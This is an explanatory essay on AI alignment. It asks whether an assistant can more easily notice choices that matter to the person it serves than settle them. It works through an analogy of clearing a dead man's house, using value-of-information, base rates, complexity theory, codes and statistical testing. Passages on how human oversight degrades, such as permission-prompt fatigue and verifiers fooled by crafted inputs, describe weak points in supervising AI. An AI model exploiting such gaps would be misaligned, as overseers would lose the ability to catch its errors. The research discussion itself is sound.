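# Whether Noticing a Problem Is Easier Than Solving It, Applied to Human Values

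## What does it mean to say that noticing a value question is easier than answering it?

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems act as the people they work for would want. A recurring difficulty is that nobody can write down everything a person cares about. One proposed solution is for the system to do the routine parts of a job by itself and ask the person whenever a choice might matter to them. This requires the system to notice such choices, and the proposal is attractive largely because noticing them looks much easier than knowing how to settle them.

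Suppose a man has died and his daughter asks an assistant, either a person or a robot, to empty his house. The house holds 1,200 things, and the assistant must throw most of them away without asking about each one. The daughter would be very sorry to lose a few of them, but she has not said which, partly because she does not know what is in the drawers.

An object's price is a poor guide to whether the daughter would miss it. Cesur Soysal, Prigerson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 bereaved adults, most of them young women, for *Behavioral interactions and emotional engagement with loss-related objects in bereavement*, and found that 83.2% had kept an object connected with the person who died. Such an object matters because of its tie to the dead person, so in this house it could as easily be a chipped mug or a hair clip as a gold watch. The assistant also can't always put everything into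 storage until the daughter feels ready. *How does housing affect end-of-life care and bereavement in low-income communities?*, an interview study from the United Kingdom, includes bereaved people who had very little time to clear a rented home, in one case less than a week.

The daughter is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for and can ask. Detection means recognizing that a choice might matter to the principal, without saying which option is right. Resolution means working out which option she would want, or should want, on reflection. If the assistant finds a shoebox of letters in unfamiliar handwriting and recognizes that she may care about them, it has detected a value question. It has resolved the question only if it also knows what she would want done with the letters, for example that she would want them burnt unread.

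If value questions are easy to notice, an assistant doesn't need to know most of what the daughter values. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, describes two extremes of what a system might learn about someone. It could learn her long-term preferences so fully that it could go on pursuing her goals after her death, or only the smaller aims she is pursuing now, such as making an appointment. An assistant that can ask her has less need of the first kind of learning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is hopeful about how little such a system must know. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that it doesn't need particularly accurate models of a person's preferences to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. Almost anyone would share those objections,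 so they are easier to predict than how she feels about a hair clip.

### When a question is worth asking

The assistant should ask when the expected loss from acting wrongly exceeds the cost of the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the rule a form that a language model can apply. The assistant has beliefs b about what the principal wants, which they write as θ, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be if she wanted θ. If it acts now, the best it can expect is

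V(b) = the maximum over actions a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

A question q has several possible answers y, and each would leave the assistant with revised beliefs. The value of the information is the average improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(beliefs after answer y) − V(b).

The assistant asks the question q whose value of information, VoI(q), most exceeds the penalty c for asking it. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the assistant acts without asking. When an answer would remove all doubt, VoI(q) equals the expected regret, which is how much the assistant expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information.

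To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that asking the daughter a question does 1 unit of harm by bothering her, throwing away something she wanted does 300, and keeping something she did not want does 5 by taking up boxes and van space. Her answer, when she gives one, settles the matter.

- A chipped mug has a 1% chance of being something she wants. Throwing it away carries an expected loss of 3 and keeping it a loss of 4.95. Even the better option loses more than 1, so the assistant should ask.
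- An old newspaper has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Throwing it away carries an expected loss of 0.03, and the assistant should throw it away.
- A wedding ring has a 99% chance. Keeping it carries an expected loss of 0.05, and the assistant should keep it without a word.

The ring matters more than anything else in the house, but it is still not worth asking about. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a question cannot have positive information value if its answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its possible next actions. Detection therefore only identifies candidates for a question, and the agent must also be unsure which option is right before a question is worth asking.

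The mug example also shows why we might hope that noticing is easier than answering. The assistant only needs to know that the expected loss is above 1, and it would ask whether its estimate was 2 or 30. But the 1% and the 300 are both guesses about the daughter. An assistant that put the mug's chance at 1 in 10,000 wouldn't ask about it, so it would never find out that it should have.

People seem to roughly follow this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 participants requests such as fetching a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake was minor, like opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a 100-point scale, the rated likelihood of asking for clarification rose by about 20 points once there was any uncertainty, and hardly changed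 when the uncertainty grew further. The prospect of a serious mistake added only 4 to 5 points.

House clearance is a bad setting for an assistant to learn by doing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes how an assistant can learn from acting when the user can correct the action afterwards. An assistant could put the mug on a pile marked "to go" and give the daughter a chance to object as she walks past, but once the lorry has left, her correction comes too late to save the mug.

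The cost c also varies. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention, with separate costs for interrupting her, for the time she spends answering and for each period a task stays unfinished. An agent in their model may search old records before it asks, or keep searching while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. They prove that no policy that considers each task in isolation is optimal, because the best question to ask next depends on all the others in the queue. In the house, the cost of asking about the mug depends on whether the letters are also waiting, and the assistant might do better to look for the mug in the family photographs first. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists choosing what to ask about among the standard difficulties of having an advanced system check with its user.

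### What "easier" could mean

Detection might be easier in that it takes less computation. Glancing at each of 1,200 objects is quick, but working out what the daughter would decide about the letters after proper thought could take a long time, even for someone who knew the whole family history.

"Easier" might also mean that noticing a value question takes less information about the principal than answering it does. A stranger can guess that handwritten letters may matter to her, but only someone who knows who wrote them could guess that she wants them gone.

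"Easier" could also mean that a detector makes fewer errors than a resolver, or less harmful ones. A false alarm about something that doesn't matter wastes a minute of the daughter's time, but if the detector misses something that does matter, that thing goes to the tip, which is no less harmful than resolving the question wrongly.

A detector can have one of these advantages without the other. One trained on thirty years of the daughter's correspondence might run in a millisecond and still need an enormous amount of information about her. The instruction "flag anything handwritten" needs no information about her, but it misses the hair clip. So an argument from computer science that checking takes fewer steps than searching supports the claim about computation, but doesn't show how much an assistant must know about the person it works for.

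### Misses, false alarms and a budget of questions

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), a paper on detecting break-ins to computer systems, notes that a detector that calls every event an intrusion has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. The equivalent in the house is asking about all 1,200 things, which the daughter hired an assistant to avoid. The claim that detection is easy is therefore meaningful only if it is about a detector that can ask a limited number of questions.

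Suppose that 12 of the 1,200 things, or 1%, matter. Suppose also that the detector flags 95% of the things that matter (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it rightly flags 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 things, misses 0.6, and wrongly flags 0.05 × 1,188 = 59.4. That makes about 71 questions, of which about 11, or one in six, concern something that matters.

| Detector | Questions asked | About things that matter | Missed on average |
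|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 1,200 | 12 (1%) | 0 |
| 95% sensitivity, 20% false alarms | 249 | 11.4 (5%) | 0.6 |
| 95% sensitivity, 5% false alarms | 71 | 11.4 (16%) | 0.6 |
| 95% sensitivity, 1% false alarms | 23 | 11.4 (49%) | 0.6 |

The detector misses an average of 0.6 of the twelve items that matter in each house. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all twelve is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, so in nearly half of such houses something that mattered is thrown away.

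When a detector is right 95% of the time, most people are surprised that so few of the questions it raises are useful. The share is low because of the base rate. Things that do not matter are so common that a small percentage of them outnumbers nearly all of the things that do. The same arithmetic applies to medical screening tests. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) quotes figures for a rapid COVID test that detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of healthy people. If 10% of the population has the virus, 81.6% of positive results are right, but if 0.05% has it, only 2% are. In the study, 86 people, 30 of them physicians, were given eight problems of this kind, and most of the answers to each problem were wrong.

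By the invented figures above, asking is well worthwhile even if only one question in six is useful. The 71 questions use up 71 units, and the 11 useful ones save things worth more than 3,000. But a base rate of 1% is generous. Axelsson considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which about 20 belong to an intrusion. Even with a perfect detection rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of the alarms would be false. An assistant that makes thousands of trivial choices for each one that matters has a base rate closer to that of Axelsson's network than to that of the house.

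False alarms also do harm beyond the time they take. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of a programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify asking less often, but they fit Axelsson's prediction. If the daughter, worn down by 60 pointless questions, approves a quarter of the rest without looking, she misses nearly three things that mattered and that the assistant correctly flagged, which is more than the detector missed.

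The 95% is also an assumption, and it may not hold when targets are rare. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the frequency of targets in a visual search task from 50% to 1%, the rate in the house, people's misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. At that rate the daughter would lose between three and four of her twelve things. The usual account, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, is that people searching for rare things can still tell a target from the rest about as well as before, but demand more evidence before saying they have found one. A detector that does well on a test where half the cases matter may therefore do much worse in a real house.

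There is also a theoretical limit on how rarely an agent can safely ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations where some mistakes are irreparable, and in each one either acts or asks a mentor. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would and even if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent avoids this only if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn in a setting where no mistake is irreparable. Then its rate of asking and its extra risk can both shrink towards zero. For the assistant, asking few questions is safe only to the extent that the daughter's wishes follow a pattern it could learn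 from her answers.

Three analogies support the idea that a detector could keep to such a budget. Checking a proposed answer, such as a completed sudoku, often takes less work than finding one. A mechanic can hear that an engine sounds wrong before anyone knows what is wrong with it. A critic can judge a performance they could not give. Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) raises an objection to all three: someone with a shallow grasp of a language often cannot see that a sentence is ambiguous. In the same way, perhaps nobody can tell what matters in the house without already knowing what the daughter cares about.

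## Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

Suppose the dead man's relatives are arguing about whether the piano, the desk and the clock should each stay in the family or go. Seven relatives have each named three wishes, and each will be content if at least one of those wishes comes true.

| Relative | Wishes |
|---|---|
| A | piano stays, desk stays, clock stays |
| B | piano stays, desk stays, clock goes |
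| C | piano stays, desk goes, clock stays |
| D | piano stays, desk goes, clock goes |
| E | piano goes, desk stays, clock stays |
| F | piano goes, desk goes, clock stays |
| G | piano goes, desk goes, clock goes |

There are eight possible arrangements, and each relative objects only to the one that grants none of their three wishes. The only arrangement that none of the seven relatives objects to is keeping the piano and the clock and letting the desk go. Finding it by trial could take eight attempts, but anyone who already has it can check it by going through the list once.

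This puzzle is a small instance of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of three-part conditions can all be true at once. With 300 things instead of three, the puzzle would have about 2 × 10^90 possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer could still check one arrangement against a few thousand relatives in a moment.

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm answers every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every instance whose answer is yes has a certificate, extra information that lets a checker confirm the yes in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the arrangement itself. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker with a fast algorithm can ignore the certificate and compute the answer. Nobody knows whether every problem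 in NP is also in P.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the P versus NP question with a search through Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with one another. Checking such a group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. This problem is equivalent to 3-SAT and tens of thousands of others, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all. Fortnow believes that no such algorithm exists, but doesn't expect to live to see a proof. Even if P and NP differ, ordinary software could still cope well with the cases people care about, so a proof might matter little in practice.

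### Finding became cheaper in October 2026

Many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, where n is the number of yes-or-no variables. In August 2026 the best running time on record was about 1.307^n, or roughly 2^(0.386n), according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), a page that tracks the problem. Each extra variable therefore multiplied the work by about 1.307. The hypothesis implied that even if researchers lowered this factor, they could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

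The hypothesis is false. Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An OpenAI model found an algorithm that handles n variables and m conditions in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The first factor is polynomial. The exponent of the second is n times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any positive c, however small. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found a similar algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Within weeks, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

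None of this would help the family. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every arrangement unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT introduces too many variables. P versus NP also remains open, although Zhang reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs in November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP means that no efficient arithmetic circuit can compute certain polynomials.

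The refutation still weakens the analogy a little. For 27 years, the belief that finding a solution was hard rested on nobody having found a better method. When we say that resolving a value question must be hard, we may be making the same kind of guess.

### Showing that a number has a factor without finding one

The best case for the analogy comes from arithmetic. We can prove that a number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding any of them, and a detector is supposed to do something similar for values.

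Fermat's little theorem states that if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. To test 91, take a = 2 and work out the remainder of 2^90. Repeated squaring keeps the numbers small, since we can replace each result by its remainder before squaring again:

- 2^2, 2^4 and 2^8 leave 4, 16 and 74.
- 2^16, 2^32 and 2^64 leave 16, 74 and 16.

If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, we can find the actual remainder by multiplying the remainders of 2^64, 2^16, 2^8 and 2^2, which are 16, 16, 74 and 4. Their product leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, so we know that 91 is not prime without having found its factors, 7 and 13.

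This test saves more work on larger numbers. RSA-896, a 270-digit public challenge number, takes about 900 squarings to test, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Finding its factors took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Weis, who found the factors with Claude, published them in *RSA-896* (2026), and anyone can confirm them with one multiplication.

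Fermat's test misses some composite numbers. The number 341 is 11 × 31, but 2^340 leaves remainder 1 on division by 341, so the test with a = 2 does not expose it. A better test also checks the squarings used to compute the power. If p is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 on division by p are 1 and p − 1. For 341, one step squares 32 to get 1,024, which leaves remainder 1, so 341 cannot be prime. (This step also reveals the factors, since 32 − 1 is 31. A large number like RSA-896 will nearly always fail the simpler test, which reveals no factor.) Michael Rabin showed that if we choose a at random, a composite number passes the better test at most a quarter of the time. Its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is below one in a trillion.

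Gary Miller had already shown in 1976 that trying a limited list of values of a would remove the luck, if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the November 2026 proof of that hypothesis for the functions Miller's test needs, so the test no longer rests on an assumption.

In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time primality test that needed no such assumption. They started from the fact that n is prime exactly when n divides every coefficient of (X + 1)^n between the first and the last. For n = 3 the coefficients are 1, 3, 3, 1, and 3 divides both middle ones. For n = 4 they are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and 4 does not divide 6. A large n has far too many coefficients to check, but they proved that a much smaller calculation of the same kind is enough.

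Telling whether a number has a factor other than 1 and itself is in P, but nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding the factor on an ordinary computer, or proved that none exists. Factoring records moved quickly in 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported the factoring of an 862-bit number on September 3, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) covered the next record, RSA-896. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes these results to faster engineering rather than new mathematics, and estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the present standard, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Google DeepMind's agents have also made older 1,024-bit keys cheaper to attack (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026).

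In late November Scott Aaronson passed on a rumor that an AI company had found a polynomial-time method for factoring. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces the rumor to Google papers that only prove how long the existing method takes, without relying on unproven assumptions. If someone did find a polynomial-time method, compositeness would no longer be a good example of a problem that is much easier to detect than to resolve.

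A larger difference between 91 and the house is that the number contains everything needed to factor it, so the person doing the arithmetic is short only of time. The daughter's attachment to a hair clip can't be learned from the clip itself. If the assistant had a formula that gave her feelings about any object, it could quickly apply it 1,200 times, but it has no such formula, and more computing power wouldn't supply one. The arithmetic is therefore relevant only to how much computation detection takes.

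### A detailed detector gives the answer away

Complexity theory also has cases in which telling whether a solution exists is about as hard as finding one. Suppose an oracle can tell the family whether a solution exists, but not what it is. They ask whether everyone can be content if the piano stays, and the answer is yes. They then ask whether the desk can stay too, and the answer is no, so the desk must go. A third question settles the clock. With n things, n questions are enough. The same method works for 3-SAT, so a fast way to tell whether a formula has a solution would also give a fast way to find one.

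*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that some intractable tasks of generating text under constraints become tractable when the program writing the text can consult a checker that decides whether an unfinished text can still be completed correctly.

Factoring works the same way if we ask a more specific question. Knowing only that 91 isn't prime doesn't help us find its factors, but if an oracle can tell us whether 91 has a factor between 2 and any number we choose, we can find 7 in a few steps by halving the range each time.

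A detector may need less knowledge than a resolver only if it is vague. One that reports "the daughter may care about these letters" leaves open what to do with them. But suppose the assistant can check each option with the detector, such as burning the letters or giving them to her aunt, and the detector reliably predicts whether she would mind. Its answers then resolve the question, so there is no reason to expect it to need less knowledge of the daughter than a resolver does.

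### Was "easy to check" assumed from the start?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people infer too much from P versus NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P ≠ NP, then some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but that is no reason to believe that checking is easy for problems outside NP.

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether computer programs halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since "print hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt and halts if the checker predicts that it won't, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

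Some short programs are hard to check. In a few minutes, a programmer could write a program that tries whole numbers one after another and stops if it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, which shows that the program would run forever.

Paul Christiano replied that most people get the intuition from everyday experience, such as finding it easier to review a paper than to write one, rather than from P versus NP. He also argued that the halting example depends on borderline cases. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes delicate instruments, but the person who ordered the pile can just ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that is hard to check can ask for one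 that obviously halts.

Rejecting an answer that is hard to check works well when someone can produce another. If the daughter can't follow the assistant's plan for clearing the attic, she can refuse it and ask for a simpler one. This works less well for the attic's contents, because the man who filled the drawers is dead. If the assistant can't tell whether a shoebox is rubbish, it can't request one that is easier to judge. It can only keep the box or ask about it, and both options have drawbacks.

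The reply also works only if the checker knows when it is unsure. Wentworth answered Christiano that a verifier has to cope with every possible input, including those designed to fool it. Nobody designed the hair clip to fool the assistant, but it looks like rubbish rather than a borderline case, so a policy of sending back whatever seems doubtful would never apply to it.

Another participant in the exchange defended the lesson from P versus NP by pointing out that P and NP are classes of problems, and that a problem has no single fixed way of proving its answers. Suppose an algorithm finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A checker can then take an empty certificate and run that algorithm itself. Checking is therefore never harder than finding, as long as the proof system can be chosen freely.

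The reply is correct, but it uses "finding" in a different sense from Wentworth's example, where the generator picks its own easy program. In the reply, the generator has to answer whatever instance it receives. The assistant is in this second position because it doesn't choose what is in the house. If it knew what the daughter wanted done with each thing, and how much she would mind a mistake, it could also tell which choices mattered. So detecting the choices that matter can't require more knowledge than fully resolving them, but this argument doesn't show that it requires any less.

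In practice, checking an answer is not always easy. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof, then had nothing to say when asked for the intuition behind it. He gave up on fully understanding some famous results, and he takes on trust the mathematics from other fields that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena used. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one night, faster than people could read them, and Fortnow predicted in *Open No More* (2026) that it would take a while to process them all.

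Machines can narrow that gap if someone has written the proof in a formal language such as Lean. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, yet Rubinstein's four separate machine checks finished without errors the day after the announcement. The guide for human readers was still a working draft, so checking the proof was much easier than understanding it. But Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer verifies a different theorem from the one intended. A person still has to compare the formal statement with what the mathematicians meant, as Szeider did for OpenAI's result, and in that case the statement was correct. Nobody can make that comparison for the daughter's wishes, because they have no formal statement.

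### Confirming a flaw and showing that there is none

Christiano's better reply is that flaws are easier to confirm once someone points them out. It can be extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. If the explanation is too difficult to follow, the person who found the hole can prove it by breaking into the system. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behavior, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly after someone showed it to them.

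A flaw in a proof can be hard to find but easy to confirm. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years. Then Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method failed, and that one example was enough to confirm the flaw.

Wentworth doubted that flaws are always so easy to confirm. If there were flaws that people could not recognize even after someone pointed them out, we would mostly fail to notice them, so their apparent absence is weak evidence that they don't exist. Wentworth thinks jury trials suggest that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly identified the hole in another's argument. Christiano answered that we can look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and for fields like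 software where a demonstration settles the argument. I find Christiano more convincing about software, but disputes about what somebody would have wanted seem closer to jury trials, since there may be no demonstration to run.

Even if Christiano is entirely right, confirming a flaw is a different task from establishing that there are none, and complexity theory separates the two. Suppose an eighth relative, H, joins the argument about the furniture and will be satisfied if the piano goes, the desk stays or the clock goes. H objects to the only arrangement that satisfied the other seven, so now no arrangement pleases everyone. The assistant can't prove this to the family by showing them an arrangement. It could list all eight arrangements and name the person who objects to each, but for 300 items the list would have 10^90 lines.

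There is a shorter argument for these eight relatives. A and B differ only over the clock, so satisfying both requires the piano or the desk to stay. C and D likewise require the piano to stay or the desk to go, and together these two conditions force the piano to stay. E and H require the piano to go or the desk to stay, and F and G require the piano or the desk to go, so together they force the piano to go. The piano can't both stay and go, so the eight relatives can't all be satisfied. Such arguments are not always short. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that for some families of impossible conditions, every argument of this form is exponentially long.

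A problem is in coNP if every instance whose answer is no has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP, because an arrangement that meets all the conditions proves that the answer is yes. Most researchers believe that 3-SAT is not in coNP, which would mean that some impossible sets of conditions have no short proof of any kind that they are impossible. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. The algorithms of October 2026 count the arrangements that work, so a count of zero shows that there are none. In theory, they reduced the computation needed to show this, but they did not supply a short certificate that a doubter could check.

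Proving that something doesn't exist is sometimes easy. The claim that a number has no factors besides 1 and itself covers every possible factor, but primality tests can confirm it quickly because mathematicians found a property that all primes and no other numbers have. An assistant would need a similar observable property that reliably indicates that something doesn't matter.

### One letter and a bag of rubbish

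When a detector flags a letter as possibly important, the assistant can check by showing it to the daughter, which takes a minute and doesn't require her to look at anything else. When the detector flags nothing and the assistant fills a bag and carries it out, she would have to look at everything in the bag to confirm that none of it matters. She might also have to open the books, in case there is an inscription or a pressed flower.

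The earlier 71-question detector left about 1,129 things unflagged, enough to fill about 28 bags of 40. Any one bag has only about a 2% chance of containing something that matters, but the claim that nothing in any of the bags matters is right only 54% of the time.

Spot checks don't help much. If those bags contain exactly one thing that matters, and the daughter looks through 100 things at random, she has a 9% chance of finding it. She is much more likely to miss it and be wrongly reassured.

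Reviewers miss some errors and auditors miss some frauds, but Christiano argues that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. That is reasonable for fraud, since a real chance of being caught may deter the next person. In the hair clip case, there is no one to deter. Whether a 95% detection rate is good enough in the house depends on how bad it is to lose the remaining 5%, and confirming flags won't show the assistant what it has missed.

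Christiano also expects people to use AI systems to find flaws, which the people then confirm. A second assistant could search the bags for something the daughter would want. If it pulls out a hair clip and explains that her mother is wearing it in the wedding photograph, the daughter can tell at once whether it was right to stop the lorry. If it finds nothing, how much she learns depends on how good its search was, and so on whether it looked at the photographs.

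An assistant can sometimes do better by finding an equivalent of a primality test for the house's contents. It can safely discard a bag of unopened tins from last week's supermarket delivery without asking the daughter about each one, because it knows how they got there and can replace them. It could sort the house's contents into categories like that and ask her only about the rest. But "replaceable things don't matter" is itself a claim about what she values. It is probably true of the tins, but it would be false of a cheap mug, identical to thousands of others, that her father drank from every morning.

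## Can something be seen to be wrong before anyone knows what is wrong?

A mechanic can hear that an engine sounds wrong before knowing what is wrong with it. Coding theory and statistics have exact versions of this skill, in which detecting a fault is provably easier than identifying it. In each case, the detector starts with a precise definition of "normal".

### Detecting errors in a message

Suppose the assistant asks the daughter whether to keep the clock, and she answers over a line that sometimes changes a 1 to a 0 or a 0 to a 1. If she sends a single digit, 1 for "keep" or 0 for "discard", an error turns one valid answer into the other and the assistant doesn't notice. So they agree to use 111 for "keep" and 000 for "discard". If 110 arrives, the assistant knows something went wrong, because she would never have sent that.

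The assistant may also know what she meant, depending on how many errors the line can make. If at most one digit has changed, she sent 111. If two may have changed, she could also have sent 000, and the assistant can't tell which. The code detects up to two errors but corrects only one. It can't detect three errors, because they turn 111 into 000, which she could also have sent.

The distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. A code's minimum distance d is the smallest distance between any two of its valid strings, or codewords. The receiver can detect up to d − 1 errors, because that many can't turn one codeword into another. To correct errors, the receiver needs the damaged string to be closer to the original codeword than to any other, which is guaranteed only for up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. A code of distance 7, for example, detects up to six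 errors but corrects only up to three.

A receiver who corrects errors gives up some ability to detect them. When 110 arrives, the assistant can either assume that the daughter meant 111 or ask her to repeat herself. If it always corrects the message, two errors will make it confidently do the wrong thing. In general, a code can correct up to t errors while detecting up to s, where s is at least t, only if t + s is less than the code's minimum distance, d.

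Richard Hamming's seven-digit code is an extreme case. It has 16 codewords, any two of which differ in at least three digits. Each codeword has seven neighbors that differ from it in one digit, so the codewords and their neighbors make up 16 × 8 = 128 strings, which is every possible seven-digit binary string. Every string is therefore either a codeword or one digit away from exactly one codeword. A receiver that always corrects can decode any string, but after two errors it always chooses the wrong codeword.

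Detecting an error also takes fewer extra digits than correcting one. To let the receiver detect a single error in 1,000 binary digits, the sender adds one digit, chosen to make the number of 1s even. Any single error will then make that number odd. To correct the error, the receiver has to know which digit changed. This takes ten extra digits, because there are then 1,011 possibilities (an error in any of the 1,010 digits, or no error) and nine digits can distinguish only 512.

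All of this depends on the sender and the receiver sharing a list of codewords. The daughter and the assistant agreed on theirs in advance, and she sent three digits instead of one, but nobody arranged the contents of her father's house so that a mistake in clearing it would show.

### Testing whether a pattern has changed

Statisticians can detect a change even when nobody has built in redundancy. *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (Blanc, Canonne and Waingarten, 2025) describes a hypothetical telescope with an array of n cells. Every second, a particle hits one of the cells, and the telescope records which one. Normally every cell is equally likely to be hit. The observers hope that something interesting in the sky will make some cells more likely to be hit than others, and they want to know how soon they could tell.

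The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose half the cells become 20% more likely to be hit and the other half 20% less likely. The chance that a particle lands in the favored half rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the distance ε is 0.1. Distinguishing a uniform distribution over n cells from any distribution at least ε away takes about √n/ε² observations. Learning the whole distribution to within ε takes about n/ε². *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) gives a simple proof of this second result, which is standard.

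For 10,000 cells and a distance of 0.1, leaving out constant factors, the numbers are:

| What the observers want | What they know about the change | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| To tell whether the pattern has changed | Which half of the cells it would favor | 100 |
| To tell whether the pattern has changed | Nothing except its size | 10,000 |
| To learn every cell's probability | Nothing | 1,000,000 |

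With 10,000 observations, each cell receives one hit on average and about 37% receive none, so the observers know very little about any particular cell, but they can count coincidences, which are pairs of hits that share a cell. There are about 50 million pairs, and if the cells are equally likely, about 5,000 of them will be coincidences, give or take 70. Unequal probabilities always produce more, and a distribution at distance 0.1 produces at least 4% more, or about 5,200. From the extra 200, the observers can tell that something has changed, but not which cells have become more likely. They need about a hundred hits per cell to learn that.

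The first row of the table matters for the assistant because it shows that knowing what kind of change to look for greatly reduces the data needed, even when detection takes little data without that knowledge. Observers who know need a hundredth of the data, because they can count hits in the favored half.

The observers also started out knowing the normal pattern. That pattern need not be uniform, since Blanc and colleagues report that testing against any known pattern is equivalent to testing against a uniform one. If the observers can only sample from the normal pattern, the number of observations needed rises to the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε², according to *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016). For a million cells and ε = 0.1, that is about 215,000 observations instead of 100,000, still far below the 100 million needed for learning.

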